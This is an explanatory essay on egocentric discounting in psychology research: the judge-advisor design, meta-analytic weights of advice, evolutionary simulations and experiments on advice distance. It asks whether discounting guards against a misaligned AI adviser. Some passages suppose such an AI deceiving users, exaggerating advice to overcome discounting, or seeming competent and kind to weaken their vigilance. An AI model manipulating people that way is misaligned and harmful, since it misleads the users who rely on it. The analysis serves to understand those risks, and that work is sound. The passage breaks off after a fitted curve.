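# Is people's habit of underweighting advice a sensible defense against misaligned AI?

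## What is egocentric discounting, and how large is it?

Egocentric discounting is the habit of giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, in favor of one's own opinion. Psychologists have measured it since the 1990s, mostly with factual questions. For example, a person guesses the year of a historical event, sees a stranger's guess, and can then revise their answer. People usually revise it, but they tend to move less than halfway toward the stranger's guess, even when the stranger's guesses are as accurate as their own on average. Researchers have generally treated this as a modest but persistent flaw, because people fail to use information they have been given.

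This flaw might be useful when the adviser is an AI. People increasingly ask chatbots for advice, as Maier, Wong and colleagues note in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), and some of that advice may come from a misaligned AI, one whose advice serves ends other than those of the person it advises. Those ends might be an advertiser's, or a goal that the system acquired in training and no one chose. If people already underweight advice, perhaps they already have some protection against such a system. A deceptive adviser that tries to shift someone's estimate by 100 and shifts it by only 30 does less damage than it planned. But honest advice loses the same share of its effect. Whether the protection outweighs that loss depends partly on how large the habit is and what shape it takes, and the familiar summary, that people move about 30% of the way toward advice,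 leaves out a good deal about both.

### The judge-advisor system

Most of the numbers come from one experimental design, the judge-advisor system, which dates to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. The judge makes the decision, and the adviser, a person or an AI system, gives the judge an estimate or recommendation. The judge first answers a question alone, then sees the adviser's estimate, then gives a final answer, often with a payment for accuracy. In most versions the two never talk, and the adviser gives a number without reasons. Work on AI advice still builds on this design. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), for instance, adds a personal AI assistant that the judge may consult alongside the main adviser.

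A typical case is the first experiment in Yaniv (2004), *Receiving Other People's Advice*. Thirty undergraduates estimated the dates of 15 events from the last 300 years. A computer then showed them each question again, along with their first answer and an estimate picked at random from the answers of 50 earlier students. They earned a bonus of one shekel, about $0.30, for each final answer that was more accurate than average. In the sample question, on the opening of the Suez Canal, the student's first answer is 1905 and the advice is 1830.

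Researchers summarize the judge's response in a single number:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the judge settles on 1885. The weight is then (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905), or 20/75, about 0.27. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it scores 1, and one who averages the two estimates scores 0.5. The measure makes sense only if the final estimate lies between the initial estimate and the advice, as it did more than 95% of the time in Yaniv's data. Many researchers round values outside the range to 0 or 1, which causes some problems discussed later.

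### How much weight advice deserves

The usual standard for calling 0.27 too low is 0.5, which puts the final answer at the midpoint of the two estimates. The canal example shows why. The canal opened in 1869, so the judge's answer is 36 years too late and the adviser's is 39 years too early, but the midpoint, 1867.5, is only a year and a half off. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call this bracketing, which means that the two estimates fall on different sides of the truth and their errors partly cancel. If the adviser had said 1885, both estimates would have been too late, and the midpoint would have been 26 years off, exactly the average of the two individual errors. Over many questions, averaging therefore does at least as well as the average of the two people, and better if they bracket the truth even once. Larrick and Soll found that many people don't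 realize this and expect the average of two estimates to be only as accurate as the average judge.

A judge wants to improve on her own first estimate, not on the average of her error and the adviser's. If the two are equally accurate, that average equals her own error, so averaging their estimates can only help. This is the case for 0.5 as the benchmark weight on advice between peers.

For unequal pairs, Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, give the general rule. They assume that both estimates scatter independently around the true value. Call the judge's error variance (the average squared distance from the truth) J, and the adviser's A. A final estimate that gives the advice a weight of w has an error variance of (1 − w)² × J + w² × A, which is smallest at

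w = J / (J + A)

If the judge and adviser have equal error variances, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, which halves the error variance and shrinks the typical error by about 29%. If the judge's variance is three times the adviser's, the best weight is 0.75. As long as both people know something and neither is perfect, the best weight is between 0 and 1, so even a clearly worse adviser can improve the judge's estimate.

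By the same algebra, a judge who always averages ends up no worse than she started as long as the adviser's error variance is at most three times her own. Bednarik and Schultze conclude that averaging is the better policy when differences in ability are small or hard to see, and that unequal weights are better once the judge has a rough idea of who is more accurate.

The formula can also be used to work out the relative error variances that a given weight implies. A judge who gives advice a weight of 0.27 behaves as though the adviser's error variance were 2.7 times her own. If it really is, her weight is correct and she isn't discounting the advice. Moving less than halfway toward the advice is therefore a convenient sign of egocentric discounting, but not part of its definition.

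The 50% standard is meant for honest peers and assumes that their errors center on the truth. An adviser who deliberately skews every estimate in one direction violates this assumption, and averaging with that adviser can consistently bias the judge's estimates. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) includes a similar condition in its account of the benchmark, stating that combining estimates usually helps "if the advice is well-intentioned" and the estimates are independent.

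### The size of the effect

The usual reference for egocentric discounting is Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. They ran three studies of how judges weighted advice and a fourth on how much people would pay for it. Judges could tell good advice from poor and gave it more weight, but they discounted both. To study reputation, Yaniv and Kleinberger gave some judges accurate advice at first and others inaccurate advice, then gave both groups advice of the same middling quality. Judges who had started with accurate advice cut their weights by more than the others raised theirs, so advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

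In Yaniv's experiment with historical dates, judges gave advice a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. The advisers were fellow students and slightly more accurate than the judges, with a mean error of about 50 years against 56, so their record did not justify the low weight. Yaniv also calculated, with hindsight, the best weight for each answer. The best weights averaged 0.44, so the judges fell short by 0.17, somewhat less than a comparison with 0.5 implies. The judges took their own limits into account, as the less knowledgeable half gave advice a weight of 0.33 and the more knowledgeable half 0.20.

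Perhaps surprisingly, this discounting did little harm to the judges' accuracy. The advice cut their mean error from 56.2 years to 44.8. Raising every weight by the missing 0.17 would have reduced their errors by only another 3% to 6%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The variance formula shows why. When the judge and adviser are equally accurate, a weight of 0.5 on the advice leaves 50% of the original error variance and a weight of 0.27 leaves 61%, so a judge who moves about a quarter of the way toward the advice gets most of the benefit. The result is very different when the adviser is far more accurate than the judge.

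Harvey and Fischer reported shifts of 20% to 30% in 1997, and about 30% became the standard figure. Bailey and colleagues later pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets, with 17,296 participants, and estimated 39%, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 42%. The judges' age, gender and national culture had no detectable effect, although the sample included very few children or people over 65. What judges had heard about the adviser did have an effect. The last column below shows the result of applying the variance formula to the weights Bailey and colleagues report.

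| Description of the adviser | Average weight of advice | Adviser's error variance, relative to the judge's, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests low quality | 32% | 2.1 times |
| Neutral | 37% | 1.7 times |
| Suggests high quality | 48% | 1.1 times |

The middle row is the clearest case of discounting. A neutral adviser was typically another participant, and there is no reason to think that other participants are that much worse than the judge. Advisers in the "high quality" row were described in ways that implied they were better than the judge, for example as experts or as the average of many people's estimates. Their advice should get more than half the weight, perhaps a lot more, so the 48% it received is too low, although Bailey and colleagues remark that it approaches the benchmark. The 32% for an adviser with a poor description may be about right, or even too high. If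 the adviser's error variance is four times the judge's, the correct weight is 20%. This bottom row is the most relevant to the question of protection, because it shows that judges who have been warned that an adviser is weak still move about a third of the way toward the advice.

Several details make the averages less reliable than they look. The gap between low and neutral descriptions was only just significant (p = 0.037) when Bailey and colleagues tested their predictors together, and they treat the two as equal in their discussion. They also found signs of publication bias, so the true overall weight is probably somewhat below 39%. Nearly all the variation comes from real differences between studies, and between conditions within studies, rather than chance. One such difference is the type of question. With a neutral adviser, judges moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions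 with one correct answer and 55% on matters of opinion or forecasts. The second figure is relevant to AI because much of what people ask it has no answer they could look up.

### Averages and individual choices

An average weight of 0.3 can arise even if nobody moved 30% of the way. In a 2009 paper, Soll and Larrick plotted the individual weights from their experiments and found three peaks, at 0, 0.5 and 1. According to Bednarik and Schultze's summary of the four experiments, judges picked one of the two estimates in close to half the cases, averaged them in about a fifth, and used some other mixture in the rest. In a 2013 talk, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Soll described the tendency as chasing the expert, meaning that people are skeptical of averaging and would rather adopt the opinion of whoever seems to know best.

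This changes how discounting could protect people from a harmful adviser. Suppose 100 people plan to put none of their savings into a fraudulent fund, and an AI urges them all to put in everything. If each person moves 30% of the way, everyone loses 30% of their savings. If 70 people ignore the advice and 30 adopt it, 70 lose nothing and 30 lose everything. The mean weight of advice is 0.3 in both cases, but in the second, discounting does nothing to reduce the losses of the people who listen.

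In *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) model this pattern in two steps. The judge first makes a quick choice to decline the advice (weight 0), adopt it (weight 1) or compromise. Only a judge who compromises then takes the more effortful step of deciding how far to move, and they model that weight as a draw from a probability distribution between 0 and 1. Because each step has its own equation, a factor such as the adviser's competence, or the distance between the advice and the first estimate, can affect one step without affecting the other. The mean weight is the share of adoptions plus the share of compromises times the average weight when compromising. For example, using invented figures, if judges decline 40% of the time, adopt 10% of the time and compromise the other 50% with an average weight of 0.4, the mean is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

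Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to data from three earlier studies and found three peaks in each. Outright refusals are common enough to lower the mean a great deal, so they account for part of what looks like a general tendency to underweight advice. But in an experiment on the distances between European capitals, judges who did compromise still leaned toward their own estimates.

Rounding stray values can create peaks at 0 and 1. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 89 people repeatedly estimated the proportion of blue and orange in a field of dots, with a recommendation from a computer. The peaks appeared only after the researchers rounded the stray values in the conventional way. More than a quarter of the responses were strays, probably in part because a mouse and slider are imprecise.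 In Soll and Larrick's data fewer than 5% of responses were strays, so the peaks there are largely genuine. Most of Love and colleagues' participants seemed to apply a fairly steady weighted average. Love and colleagues suggest that they settled on averaging because the task never changed and the right answer appeared after every trial. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a rash one day and a pension the next has neither a constant task nor immediate feedback, and may well behave more like Soll and Larrick's judges.

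### When the adviser is a machine

In research on machine advice, algorithm aversion means relying less on an algorithm than on a person whose advice is no better. Algorithm appreciation means relying more on advice when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation without checking it against other evidence. Aversion and appreciation compare one adviser with another, whereas egocentric discounting compares the adviser with oneself. A judge can therefore discount advice from both people and machines and still show algorithm appreciation by discounting the machine's advice less. When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalyzed a 2019 study of algorithm appreciation by Logg and colleagues, they traced the effect to the quick first choice. Participants adopted an algorithm's answer outright more often, but did not give it more weight when they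 compromised.

People also underweight advice from machines. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) asked participants to judge the direction of moving dots with advice from seven advisers they knew were artificial. The advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, so their advice deserved a weight of 0.5, but participants gave it only 0.36. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants their own accuracy and each adviser's. The underweighting persisted, so ignorance of the advisers' relative accuracy is unlikely to explain it.

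Love and colleagues changed the quality of the machine's recommendations partway through their dot-color experiment. At first the machine's average error was about a quarter of the participants', and they gave its advice a weight of 0.57. Later its error rose well above theirs, and the weight fell to 0.32. If we square the average errors as a rough stand-in for variances, the formula gives a best weight of about 0.94 for the accurate machine and 0.25 for the poor one. Participants therefore gave the good advice far too little weight and, if anything, gave the bad advice slightly too much. They adjusted in the right direction but by much too little, which weakens the case that discounting protects people from bad advice.

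The advisers in the standard design have no motives, which limits what we can infer from these figures about a misaligned AI. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* points out that the vast majority of these studies do not involve advice in the strict sense, an opinion that somebody offers in order to help. The judge sees a number that a stranger produced for other reasons. Zonca and colleagues deliberately avoided suggesting that their artificial advisers had goals. The 39% therefore measures how far people move toward a source they have no particular reason to suspect.

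The other feature is that the judge always commits to an answer before seeing the advice. Many people who consult a chatbot have not done so, and having an opinion already seems to be a large part of why people resist advice. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* describes three studies in which participants estimated the calories in various foods with the help of other people's opinions. Those who suspended their own judgment were less egocentric and more accurate than those who could form an estimate beforehand. Some discounting may remain even without a prior estimate, since *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* cites experiments in which judges discounted advice they received before seeing the task. Still, a person who asks the AI before forming an estimate probably resists its advice less than judges who answered first.

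## Is discounting a protection against bad advisers?

Judges discount the estimates of strangers who have nothing to gain by misleading them, so the habit may have little to do with deception. Psychologists have offered two explanations that don't involve deception. One is that judges know the reasons for their own answers but not for the adviser's. The other is that most people think they are better than average. A rival view is that people are wary by default because other people's interests seldom match their own exactly. Only this view implies that discounting exists to protect people, though a habit with another cause could still protect them by accident.

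### When judges get their own advice

The judge who dated the Suez Canal to 1905 may remember a photograph of a steamship in the canal, but she doesn't know why the adviser said 1830. It seems reasonable for her to favor the estimate she knows the reasons for.

Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, compared this explanation with the better-than-average one and concluded that neither adequately explains the habit. Participants estimated how many points basketball teams scored per game, using other statistics about the teams. Those who could no longer see the statistics when revising their estimates discounted advice just as much. Participants also overrated their own ability relative to the advisers', but the discounting remained after Soll and Mannes controlled for those ratings.

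A more direct test is to swap the labels, presenting a judge's own first answer as advice and some other number as the judge's own. A judge who relies on remembered reasons should then favor the "advice". Jaquiery, in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of a thesis on advice-taking, reports that Soll and Mannes made such a swap and that judges put more weight on whichever number was labeled as their own. But *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, which Emmanuel Trouche, Hugo Mercier and two colleagues published in 2018, mentions only the missing statistics and the ability ratings from Soll and Mannes's paper, and traces the first work with false labels to Harvey and Harries in 2004.

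Trouche and colleagues ran four label swaps of their own. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each of their answers beside one that supposedly came from another participant. In the first experiment, on one question, the "other participant's" answer was really their own, and the answer labeled as theirs was arbitrary. Of 99 people, 76 didn't notice. Those 76 moved 39% of the way from the arbitrary answer to their original one, so they favored a number they had never given. On the ordinary questions, they moved 23% of the way toward the other participant's answer. Trouche and colleagues suspected that familiarity explained the difference, since people tend to rate repeated statements as truer. When they swapped answers between two questions, so that participants had already produced both numbers, the shift fell to 26%, against 20% on ordinary questions.

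Perhaps people invent reasons for whatever answer they believe is theirs. To check this, Trouche and colleagues asked another group to answer as quickly as possible, and the weight on the swapped questions was 0.22. The test is weak because the instruction made people only about a second faster per answer.

The swaps make it unlikely that people discount advice only because they know their own reasons. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that people overrate themselves, since a judge who thinks highly of her own answers will favor any number labeled as hers. Trouche and colleagues prefer a theory they call vigilant conservatism, in which humans evolved to discount what others tell them unless they have some reason to trust it. This theory is about the habit's purpose, and overrating oneself could be how the habit works.

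### An evolutionary simulation

Jaquiery used simulations to ask whether such wariness would pay. In *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, the preceding chapter of the thesis, each population has 1,000 agents and evolves for 100 generations. Every agent makes 60 decisions in its life. For each decision, it forms an estimate of a quantity whose true value is 50. Its estimate is the truth plus random error, and some agents are more accurate than others. It then receives advice from one of about ten randomly assigned contacts and combines the two numbers:

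final estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × advice

Here w is the self-weight, 1 minus the weight of advice. An agent keeps the same self-weight all its life. After 60 decisions the agents reproduce and die, and those with smaller total errors are more likely to have offspring. The offspring inherit their parent's self-weight, with a 1% chance of a small random change, but get their accuracy and contacts at random. The starting self-weight is 0.45, just below 0.5, the best value for honest advisers of equal ability.

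In Jaquiery's simulations, advisers usually pass on their own estimates. Occasionally, an adviser moves its estimate to the other side of 50 and then three standard deviations of its own error further from 50. An adviser with a standard deviation of 1 and an estimate of 51 might say 46. Jaquiery ran 50 simulations at each of seven rates of bad advice, from zero to 1.8%.

The average self-weight moved slowly toward 50% without bad advice, but rose quickly and then held steady when some advice was bad. Jaquiery reports that bad advice on only 0.6% to 0.9% of decisions produced average self-weights of 70% to 80%, similar to those of people in judge-advisor experiments. At such rates, between 58% and 70% of agents would never receive bad advice. Most wary agents therefore lose a little by discounting good advice, while those who do receive bad advice avoid a large error.

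The direction of this result makes sense, but the rates look too low for the simulation as Jaquiery describes it. If the judge's and adviser's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, an agent with a self-weight of 0.75 accumulates about 4 units more error over 60 pieces of honest advice than one with a self-weight of 0.5. The higher self-weight reduces error by about 0.9 units for each piece of bad advice, but at a rate of 0.75% an agent receives bad advice only about once every two lifetimes. By this arithmetic, advisers would have to mislead about 7% of the time before a self-weight of 0.75 did better than 0.5. Differences in accuracy between agents change this figure somewhat, but not tenfold. The simulation therefore supports the idea that occasional deception favors some discounting, but it's doubtful that deception on fewer than 1% of decisions could explain all the discounting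 people do.

Discounting also evolved without deceivers. In a second version, advisers were honest but made errors about 30% larger than the judges', and self-weights again reached 70% to 80%. The variance formula gives 63% for a judge and adviser who differ only in this way. In a third version, agents judged whether a number was above or below 50, and the strength of their advice expressed their confidence. About half the agents exaggerated their confidence, and every agent interpreted advice as if the adviser used the same scale as itself. All the agents were honest and equally able, but discounting still evolved because the mismatch between scales made honest advice misleading. Discounting in humans is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a history of deception.

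The agents' only defense is a fixed self-weight. They can't notice that advice is implausible, and they get no feedback that would show them who is reliable. A high self-weight does well because the only alternative is to trust everybody more, so the result doesn't show that discounting would beat a more selective defense. Jaquiery acknowledges that the bad advice may be too extreme to go undetected in real life, and expects that subtler deception would have to be more common to have the same effect. The outcome also depends on the rule for reproduction. If a single agent produced the whole next generation, that agent would probably be a completely trusting one that happened never to meet a deceiver.

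### Judges who expect to be misled

People can adjust their trust from one adviser to the next, as two experiments in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* illustrate. Participants dated historical events by placing a marker spanning 11 years on a timeline. They then saw an adviser's marker, rated the advice as honest, possibly deceptive, or deceptive, and gave a final answer.

In Experiment 5, each participant had two advisers. Jaquiery told them that one would give the best advice possible and that the other "might sometimes try to direct you away from the correct answer". In fact, a computer generated both advisers' estimates in the same way, around the correct year. In Experiment 6, participants met a new adviser on every question, from either a helpful group or a group in which some members might mislead them. After exclusions, Jaquiery analyzed data from 17 of 20 participants in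 Experiment 5 and 46 of 71 in Experiment 6. The final errors below are calculated from the chapter's averages.

| | Adviser described as honest | Adviser described as sometimes misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice rated honest, Experiment 5 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Weight of advice rated honest, Experiment 6 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Error removed by advice, Experiment 5 | 9.7 years | 6.2 years |
| Error removed by advice, Experiment 6 | 5.0 years | 3.3 years |
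| Final error, Experiment 5 | 8.4 years | 13.9 years |
| Final error, Experiment 6 | 9.5 years | 12.3 years |

The warning led participants to call more of the suspect advisers' estimates deceptive. They nearly ignored those estimates, giving them average weights of 0.18 and 0.06 in the two experiments. The warning also led them to give suspect advisers less weight even when they believed the advice was honest. Much of the extra discounting therefore came from rejecting particular estimates, which fits the earlier finding that outright refusals pull the average weight down.

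Participants ended up further from the truth with the suspect advisers, which suggests that suspicion made them less accurate. But part of this gap existed before they received any advice, because their first estimates happened to be worse on those questions, by about two years in Experiment 5 and one year in Experiment 6. The suspect advice also removed less error, but the difference was not statistically reliable in either experiment (p = 0.18 and 0.06). Because no adviser ever lied, the experiments could show whether suspicion did harm but not whether it protected anyone.

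*Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* reports a clearer example of the same drawback. In a game where players' interests partly conflicted, players with weak evidence rejected honest, cooperative suggestions from better-informed players on 13% of trials and insisted on wrong answers that earned them the worst payoff.

### Are people vigilant or just stubborn?

Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than we tend to think. He reasons from evolution that communication lasts only if speakers and listeners both gain from it on average, and that listeners who believed everything would be exploited so much that they would do better to stop listening. Sperber and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, proposed that humans therefore have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation. On this view,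 people discount advice by default, but stop discounting it if the adviser seems honest and especially competent, or if the arguments are good.

There is good evidence that people pay attention to advisers' motives. Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, gave each of 626 people one of three scenarios, in which someone recommended a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. In the credit card scenario, a stranger, neighbor, close friend or romantic partner made the recommendation and would earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signed up. Across the three scenarios, participants thought less of the recommended option as the speaker's incentive grew, but the incentive mattered less when the speaker cared about them.

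Oktar and colleagues compared these answers with a model of an ideal listener. The model assumes that a speaker chooses what to recommend according to

λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

where λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for pure altruism. If the speaker is selfish and stands to earn $1,000, the bonus is enough to explain the recommendation, so the listener learns little about the card. If λ is close to 1, the bonus hardly matters. Across the 16 combinations of speaker and bonus, the average answers correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the scenario, although Oktar and colleagues did fit three of the model's parameters to the data. In a second experiment, higher incentives made people more trusting if the speaker and listener shared the payoff. A blanket habit of discounting could not produce this pattern.

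None of this explains why people discount a stranger's guess about the Suez Canal. In *Social information use and social information waste*, Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021) reviewed five kinds of experiment and found 45 studies in which adults gave too little weight to information from others, and four in which they gave it too much. They caution that this count is not a quantitative proof, but the imbalance is large. They also doubt that vigilance is the cause, because most of these participants saw answers that nobody had clearly offered as advice, so they had little reason to suspect manipulation.

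Morin and colleagues found some evidence that points the other way. In ball-and-urn experiments, each player sees one ball and the guesses of earlier players, then guesses which of two urns the ball came from. Players know that later players will see their guesses, so a guess is a kind of public message, and this seems to increase trust. In one similar task, people were more likely to follow a predecessor's advice than to copy the predecessor's action. Morin and colleagues call this evidence merely suggestive.

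Morin and colleagues also find gaps in the other explanations. Players in ball-and-urn experiments discount other people's guesses even though their own private information is just a ball someone shows them, so discounting can't depend entirely on the effort people put into their own answers. Japanese and Chinese participants also discount, so the habit isn't limited to individualistic Western cultures. Morin and colleagues conclude that no single explanation covers all the findings.

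*Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* (Watson and Morgan, 2024) reports the kind of experiment Morin and colleagues had called for, one that makes clear whether a source meant to communicate. Two players answered the same questions in turn. After a first attempt, the second player saw either the first player's advice or, by "spying", the first player's actual answer. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the task in more detail. Each player had two seconds to work out the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image, and the first player had easier images with the same answers. In the cooperative version, both players earned a reward if either was right, while in the competitive version only the player with more correct answers earned one.

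Competition made advice less honest and reduced the influence of the other player's information, as vigilance would predict. Given the choice, most second players also preferred to spy. But spied answers had more influence than advice when players could not choose which they saw, and less when they could. This pattern held whatever the incentives, and Watson and Morgan had not expected it.

According to Wu and colleagues, human players moved 34% of the way toward advice and only 37% toward spied answers. The first player could not falsify a spied answer, and it was probably more accurate than the second player's own answer because it was based on easier images. It deserved more than half the weight and got much less. Fear of being lied to can't directly explain this discounting. A defender of vigilant conservatism could reply that people discount by default, even when there is no sign of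 danger. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to distinguish from simple attachment to one's own answers.

### What an evolutionary origin would imply for AI

Even if human deception shaped people's habit of discounting advice, that wouldn't make the usual amount of discounting right for a chatbot. The best weight to give one's own judgment depends on how often an adviser misleads, how far its bad advice is from the truth, and how accurate it is the rest of the time. Evolution could only have tuned the habit to human advisers, and an AI may differ from them in all of these ways. It may be far more accurate than the user on most questions but give advice that serves someone else's ends on a few.

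The signs of a bad motive may also be missing. Participants in Oktar and colleagues' credit card scenario knew who was recommending the card and how much that person would earn. Someone who asks a chatbot about credit cards usually doesn't know whether its developer profits from the answer, and no disclosure would list a goal that the system acquired by accident in training. Apparent expertise and good arguments make people less vigilant, and a chatbot can supply both on any subject. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) raises the possibility that conversational AI bypasses human vigilance. Mercier is less worried. He considers stories about AI making misinformation radically worse to be mostly nonsense, according to the host of an interview with 80,000 Hours.

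How easily an AI could overcome discounting depends on why people discount. If they are suspicious, a misaligned AI can weaken the habit by seeming competent and kind. If they are attached to their own answers, this would be less effective, but they would also underweight good advice from an honest AI that knows better than they do.

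## Does more extreme advice move people less?

An adviser who knows that people discount advice can exaggerate. If people move 30% of the way toward any number they see, an adviser who wants to raise an estimate by 30 can recommend raising it by 100. Discounting would then do little to stop a misaligned AI that had learned how people respond to advice. Discounting would protect people better if they gave exaggerated advice less weight, and several psychologists report that they do. But exaggerated advice can still move people further than moderate advice, even if they give it less weight.

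### Relative and absolute shifts

The weight of advice is a relative measure. The harm from bad advice depends on the absolute shift, which is how far the judge moves in years, calories or dollars:

absolute shift = weight of advice × advice distance

Suppose a judge gives 40% weight to advice that is 10 units from her first estimate and 25% weight to advice that is 40 units away. She discounts the distant advice more, but it moves her 10 units, while the near advice moves her 4.

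Exaggerating stops helping an adviser only if the weight people give the advice falls fast enough as it gets further from their own estimate. When that distance doubles, the weight has to halve to keep the shift in their estimate the same. If the weight falls by less than half, the more extreme advice still moves people further, though each further step adds less, and if it falls by more than half, the advice moves them less than a milder version would.

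*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) describes two theories that disagree about whether more extreme advice moves people less. Social judgment theory, which dates from research on attitudes around 1960, holds that moderately different messages change people's minds the most. In its simplest form, the absolute shift is d − d², where d is the distance between the advice and the person's initial estimate, scaled from 0 to 1. The shift is largest at d = 0.5 and returns to zero at d = 1, so the most extreme advice has no effect. The weight given to the advice is the shift divided by d, which is 1 − d. The other theory, a stimulus-response model, holds that the shift keeps growing with distance, although each further increase may add less. Both theories allow the weight to fall with distance, so only the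 absolute shift can clearly separate them.

### The evidence that distant advice gets less weight

Yaniv took his prediction from research on attitudes. In a 1966 study by Bochner and Insko, for example, people read a message recommending anywhere from eight hours of sleep a night to none, and the more extreme recommendations had proportionally less effect. Yaniv tested the idea on advice in two experiments with historical dates. In one, 48 judges saw real answers from earlier participants, which a computer selected to be near, further from or very far from the judge's own estimate. In the other, the computer made up advice for 76 judges by moving their estimates a set number of years earlier or later. Yaniv split each group into a more and a less knowledgeable half, based on their first answers.

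The table shows the average weights. The absolute shifts in brackets are each weight multiplied by the average distance, so they are approximate, especially for the real answers.

| Judges and type of advice | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers: average distance | 24 years | 50 years | 94 years |
| More knowledgeable judges | 0.33 (8 years) | 0.27 (14 years) | 0.17 (16 years) |
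| Less knowledgeable judges | 0.44 (11 years) | 0.53 (27 years) | 0.49 (46 years) |
| Made-up advice: average distance | 18 years | 43 years | 72 years |
| More knowledgeable judges | 0.31 (5 years) | 0.28 (12 years) | 0.23 (17 years) |
| Less knowledgeable judges | 0.38 (7 years) | 0.34 (15 years) | 0.30 (22 years) |

In three of the four groups, judges give advice less weight the further it is from their own estimate, but in all four they still move further in absolute terms. The more knowledgeable judges who saw real answers came closest to a limit on how far they would move. When the advice was 94 years away instead of 50, they moved only about two years further. The less knowledgeable judges in the same experiment moved about halfway toward even the most distant answers.

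Yaniv suggests that when people see an answer far from their own, those who know the subject conclude that the adviser is wrong, while those who don't conclude that they themselves are wrong. This is reasonable when advisers are honest, but the people with the most reason to ask for help are then the least resistant to extreme advice. Half of the made-up advice pointed away from the correct date. The less knowledgeable judges gave far advice a weight of 0.34 when it pointed the wrong way and 0.29 when it pointed the right way. Their weights varied too irregularly for this difference to mean much, but there is no sign that these judges were more cautious about extreme advice when it was misleading.

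*Two to Tango* (Minson, Liberman and Ross, 2011) also found that people were less likely to move at least halfway toward a partner's estimate when the two estimates were further apart. Working in pairs, Israeli business students estimated statistics such as a family's monthly spending on food, and competitive ballroom dancers predicted the scores professional judges would give their waltz. After exchanging estimates, participants moved on average between 27% and 34% of the way toward their partner's.

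Minson and colleagues attribute this to naive realism, people's assumption that they see things as they are and that anyone who disagrees must be biased or mistaken. Dancers who perceived more disagreement with their partner thought the partner's assessment was less objective, but didn't think their own was. The partners had danced together for an average of 6.6 years, so distrust of strangers can't be the reason. But whether somebody moves at least halfway is another relative measure. A person who moves 6 units toward advice 10 units away has moved more than halfway, while a person who moves 16 units toward advice 40 units away has not, despite moving much further.

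Minson and colleagues also point out that this reluctance makes people less accurate when the other person is honest. Two estimates that are far apart are more likely to fall on opposite sides of the truth, so averaging them helps more.

People seem to ignore extreme opinions completely when they have several to choose from. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, gave 170 students two, four or eight other people's answers to questions about historical dates, then looked for simple rules that matched the students' final answers. With four or eight opinions, the rules that fit best dropped the one or two opinions furthest from the student's own and averaged the rest. With two opinions, the best match was the median of those two and the student's own estimate, which also limits the effect of an extreme opinion.

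An opinion that the judge drops has no influence, however extreme it is. Dropping distant opinions could therefore protect somebody who consults several independent sources when one is misaligned, but not somebody who asks a single chatbot. It is also a poor filter, because it keeps misleading opinions that happen to be close to the judge's own. The students would have been more accurate if they had instead dropped the opinions furthest from the group's consensus. In a second experiment, Yaniv and Milyavsky gave 75 people two made-up opinions per question, one near their own and one far from it. When both pointed away from the truth, the average error rose by 20%.

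### Six experiments on advice distance

Schultze and colleagues argued that earlier researchers could not have seen the true shape of the relationship because they had sorted either the distances or the responses into two or three categories. So Schultze's team varied the distance in small steps. In most of their experiments, a computer raised or lowered the judge's first estimate by a set percentage and presented the result as another person's answer. Each judge answered about 60 questions.

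| Experiment | Participants | Questions | Supposed adviser | Advice distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | Distances between EU capitals | Ranked 7th of 100 for accuracy | 5% to 75% |
| 2 | 31 | Calories in foods | Ranked 7th of 100 | 5% to 75% |
| 3 | 39 | Distances between EU capitals | Ranked 7th or 78th of 100 | 5% to 150% |
| 4 | 104 | Distances between EU capitals | One more competent, one less | 5% to 140%, or four fixed distances |
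| 5 | 45 | Dates in German history | Several, with no ranking | 0.05 to 1.5 times the average error |
| 6 | 98 | Calories in foods | Several, with no ranking | 5% to 150% |

Some experiments tested whether the method affected the results. Experiment 4 compared varying the advice's distance from the judge's estimate in small steps with using a few fixed distances. Experiment 5 closely followed Yaniv's procedure, with historical dates, changing advisers and a similar bonus. Neither change altered the pattern. In Experiment 6, half the judges rated how similar the advice was to their own estimate before revising that estimate, and they gave the advice about 8 percentage points less weight than the other judges did.

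In all six experiments, the weight of advice rose steeply at short distances and then slowly declined. Schultze and colleagues pooled the data and fitted a curve:

weight = 0.013 + 0.101 × ln(d) − 0.00158 × d

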